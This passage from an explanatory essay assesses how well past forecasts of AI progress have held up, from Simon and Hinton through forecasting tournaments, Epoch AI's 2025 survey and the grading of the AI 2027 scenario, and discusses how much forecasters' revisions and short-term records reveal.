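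A forecaster who accepts the bottom-right date could add ten years for firms to adopt the technology and get a date in the late 2060s, while one who accepts the top-left date and counts only what happens in a laboratory would add nothing. Another survey of programmers would not show which column is right, because all of them begin with the same 2x. Measuring the pace of AI progress a second time would be more useful, because by December 2027 that pace should be about 3.4 times the old rate in the first column, still 1.7 times in the second and close to the old rate in the third.

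## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI will surpass humans in 2027 or 2040, but people have been predicting AI's progress for seventy years, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Some famous forecasters expected far too much too soon, while most of the recent ones expected too little.

### Two early failures

AI researchers were optimistic from the start. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* recounts that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who coined the field's name, expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove mathematical theorems, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years.

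Simon forecast only that machines would be able to do the work, not that employers would adopt them. He was wrong, because in 1985 no computer could hold an ordinary conversation. Computers' ability to prove theorems had turned out to be poor evidence that they could talk, see or use tools.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. But that number can only test whether AI replaced radiologists, not whether it does better than them, as Hinton predicted it would.

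Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which Hinton gave two reasons his forecast was wrong. First, hospitals order more scans when reading them is faster and cheaper. If AI lets each radiologist read 25% more scans and hospitals order 25% more, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Second, Hinton had based the forecast on a former student who chose radiology because he didn't much like people, and who only read scans, while most radiologists also do other work.

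Hinton now says there are about a hundred approved AI systems for interpreting scans. His prediction about AI's ability to read scans may therefore have been early rather than wrong. However, approval for particular uses doesn't show that AI reads every kind of scan better than a radiologist.

### Forecasts that researchers scored

Famous failed forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember them because they failed. It is fairer to ask many people the same questions in advance and score all the answers. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes.

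Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, years earlier than either group had expected. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three others, on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. The four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent ones would be, because anyone who underestimated language models was likely to get all four wrong.

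The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

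People who already expected fast progress did better on a later set of questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Most heard about the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
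| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

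The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure that was months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that with the right starting figure, the growth rates many respondents assumed would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, also forecast much too little revenue, and her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high, according to Planned Obsolescence.

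### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the past 18 months of progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Much of the evidence comes from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. The best actual score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average of each group. AI had reached 53% a year before that deadline.

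The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and work with Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of another in November. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

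The comparison has some problems. Todd is scoring his own forecasts as well as other people's, and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He also scored several questions in October, before their deadlines at the end of 2026. Scoring early makes underestimates easier to find, because a benchmark could already have passed its forecast, while a forecast that seemed too high could still come true. But the question about how much work people do with AI's help had already closed, and most forecasters were too low on that too. They expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 5.7%.

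The choice of questions matters more. People most clearly underestimated AI in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, and they also underestimated its revenue. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

### What company leaders predicted

Todd suggests assuming that what company leaders expect in six months will take between six and 18 months. Todd calls their predictions only a little too optimistic, but 18 months is three times as long as six. If the delay is never more than a year, a five-year forecast will come true within six years, but if things can take up to three times as long as predicted, it could take 15. Predictions about the next few months aren't enough to tell which is right.

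A forecast by Dario Amodei fits the rule fairly well. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was wrong for programmers in general, and AI Forecast Ledger marks it as a miss. By mid-2026 AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, so the forecast was about a year too early for them.

The same website marks two predictions about 2025 as misses. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. The site counts only one of five settled forecasts as a hit, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025. That 20% success rate means little, because the site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, and someone can accept a bet at good odds without expecting to win.

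Altman's prediction is also too vague to grade reliably. The AI Futures Project had made much the same prediction, that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025, particularly in coding. It graded itself as fairly accurate, while another grader reached nearly the opposite verdict on Altman's prediction.

Anthropic's larger prediction, that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance at about 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says the company should also have predicted intermediate milestones so that people could check its progress.

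### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes intermediate predictions about how AI might automate its own development during 2027 and reach superintelligence around the end of that year. One of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a similar scenario in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the earlier scenario remarkably accurate but lists some misses, including a wave of AI-written propaganda that never came and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy three years before Kokotajlo expected. This is a friendly review, since its writer helped with *AI 2027*.

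The forecasters graded the newer scenario by comparing how far each measure had moved with how far they had predicted it would move. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 70 to 90%. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after 37 months (May 2028) at 65% of the predicted pace, or after 27 months (July 2027) at 90%.

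| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

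A percentage like this depends on how the graders combine very different measures. In the first grading, averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category instead, which lowered the result. In August they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-Bench miss, and the computing-power predictions for late 2025. Dropping these may explain some of the apparent improvement since February.

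The scenario overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, the measure most relevant to its plot. Second Thoughts points out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, the speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted. The AI Futures Project explains that it set the starting figure too high because METR had not yet published its trial, whose result surprised nearly everyone. In August, the forecasters said their biggest error was overestimating how much the public would worry about AI. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects, which had not happened by then.

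Ramez Naam compares the scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google instead of benchmarks, and finds that it overestimated the length of tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Part of that gap reflects differences in how people measure task length.

Even if all the scenario's predictions so far had been correct, that would not show that the rest will come true. Its predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly continue trends that were already visible, while its most controversial claim, that progress will speed up enormously once AI automates research, is about 2027.

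### Medians that moved later, then earlier

The *AI 2027* forecasters have also changed their dates many times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past median dates for AGI, defined as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Some of the older figures are rough reconstructions from forecasts of related events.

| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
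| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2030, so he still saw an even chance of AGI by about then. But many readers thought the later medians showed that the AI 2027 scenario had failed. Marcus wrote that month in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and that Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

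Some newspapers also exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode, the single most likely year, with the new median. The scenario's 2027 date was close to the forecasters' mode. The mode is usually earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. A forecaster can think 2027 is more likely than any other year and still give AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving before 2031. The comparison made it look as if Kokotajlo had added almost four years, but his median had moved by about two and a half.

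Whether so many revisions are a bad sign depends partly on their size. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and uses new evidence correctly, the squared changes in that probability, up to the outcome, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a forecast that starts at 50%, this is 0.25. A 20-point change contributes 0.04, so a forecaster who starts at 50% and regularly makes more than six such changes before the outcome is probably overreacting.

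The forecasters' published medians allow only a rough check of whether they revised their forecasts too much. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by a given year rises by ten percentage points per year near his median. Moving the median two and a half years later and then one and a half years earlier would change the probability by about 25 points and then 15. The squares of these changes (0.25 and 0.15) add up to 0.085, which isn't excessive for two revisions in a year.

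The older changes are more suspicious. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved the median earlier five times in a row, by a total of 29 years. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been only one in 16. Lifland was probably reacting too slowly. The AI researchers whose combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 may also have reacted too slowly.

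The reasons for a revision also matter. In early 2026 both forecasters moved their dates earlier because new models were improving faster than they had expected, which is what a forecaster should do. In July 2025 Lifland had moved his date later, partly because of METR's trial but also because of mistakes in the group's own forecasting model. Those mistakes show that the previous date was less reliable than it looked.

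Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who brought their forecasts forward in November 2026 should have done so months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal progress. This seems partly fair, but the companies had reasons to exaggerate, and it was sensible to give METR's investigation more weight than the companies' own reports.

### What a good short-term record is worth

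A forecaster who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may still be wrong about when AI will surpass humans. Epoch AI found that people who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Forecasters may disagree about the date because they interpret benchmark scores differently. Lifland and Ege Erdil might expect the same result on a programming test, but Erdil has longer timelines partly because he thinks such tests are weaker evidence of progress towards automating all work.

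Short-term results can settle a disagreement only if the two sides predict different results. Suppose a forecaster who expects AI to surpass humans early and one who expects it late initially seem equally likely to be right. If the early forecaster gave a 60% chance to something that then happened and the late one gave it 50%, the early forecaster is now about 55% likely to be right. If they had given it 90% and 10%, the figure would be 90%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a similar limit in the 2022 tournament, where participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

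Weather forecasters make thousands of predictions, so we can check whether it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance. Nobody can build such a record for predicting when AI will surpass humans, because under any given definition it will happen only once. Forecasters do have a record on possible precursors, and the case for expecting rapid improvement is now strong for skills whose results can be checked.

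The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the result will barely distinguish the two groups, since the superforecasters will have given the correct answer 99% and the experts 91%.
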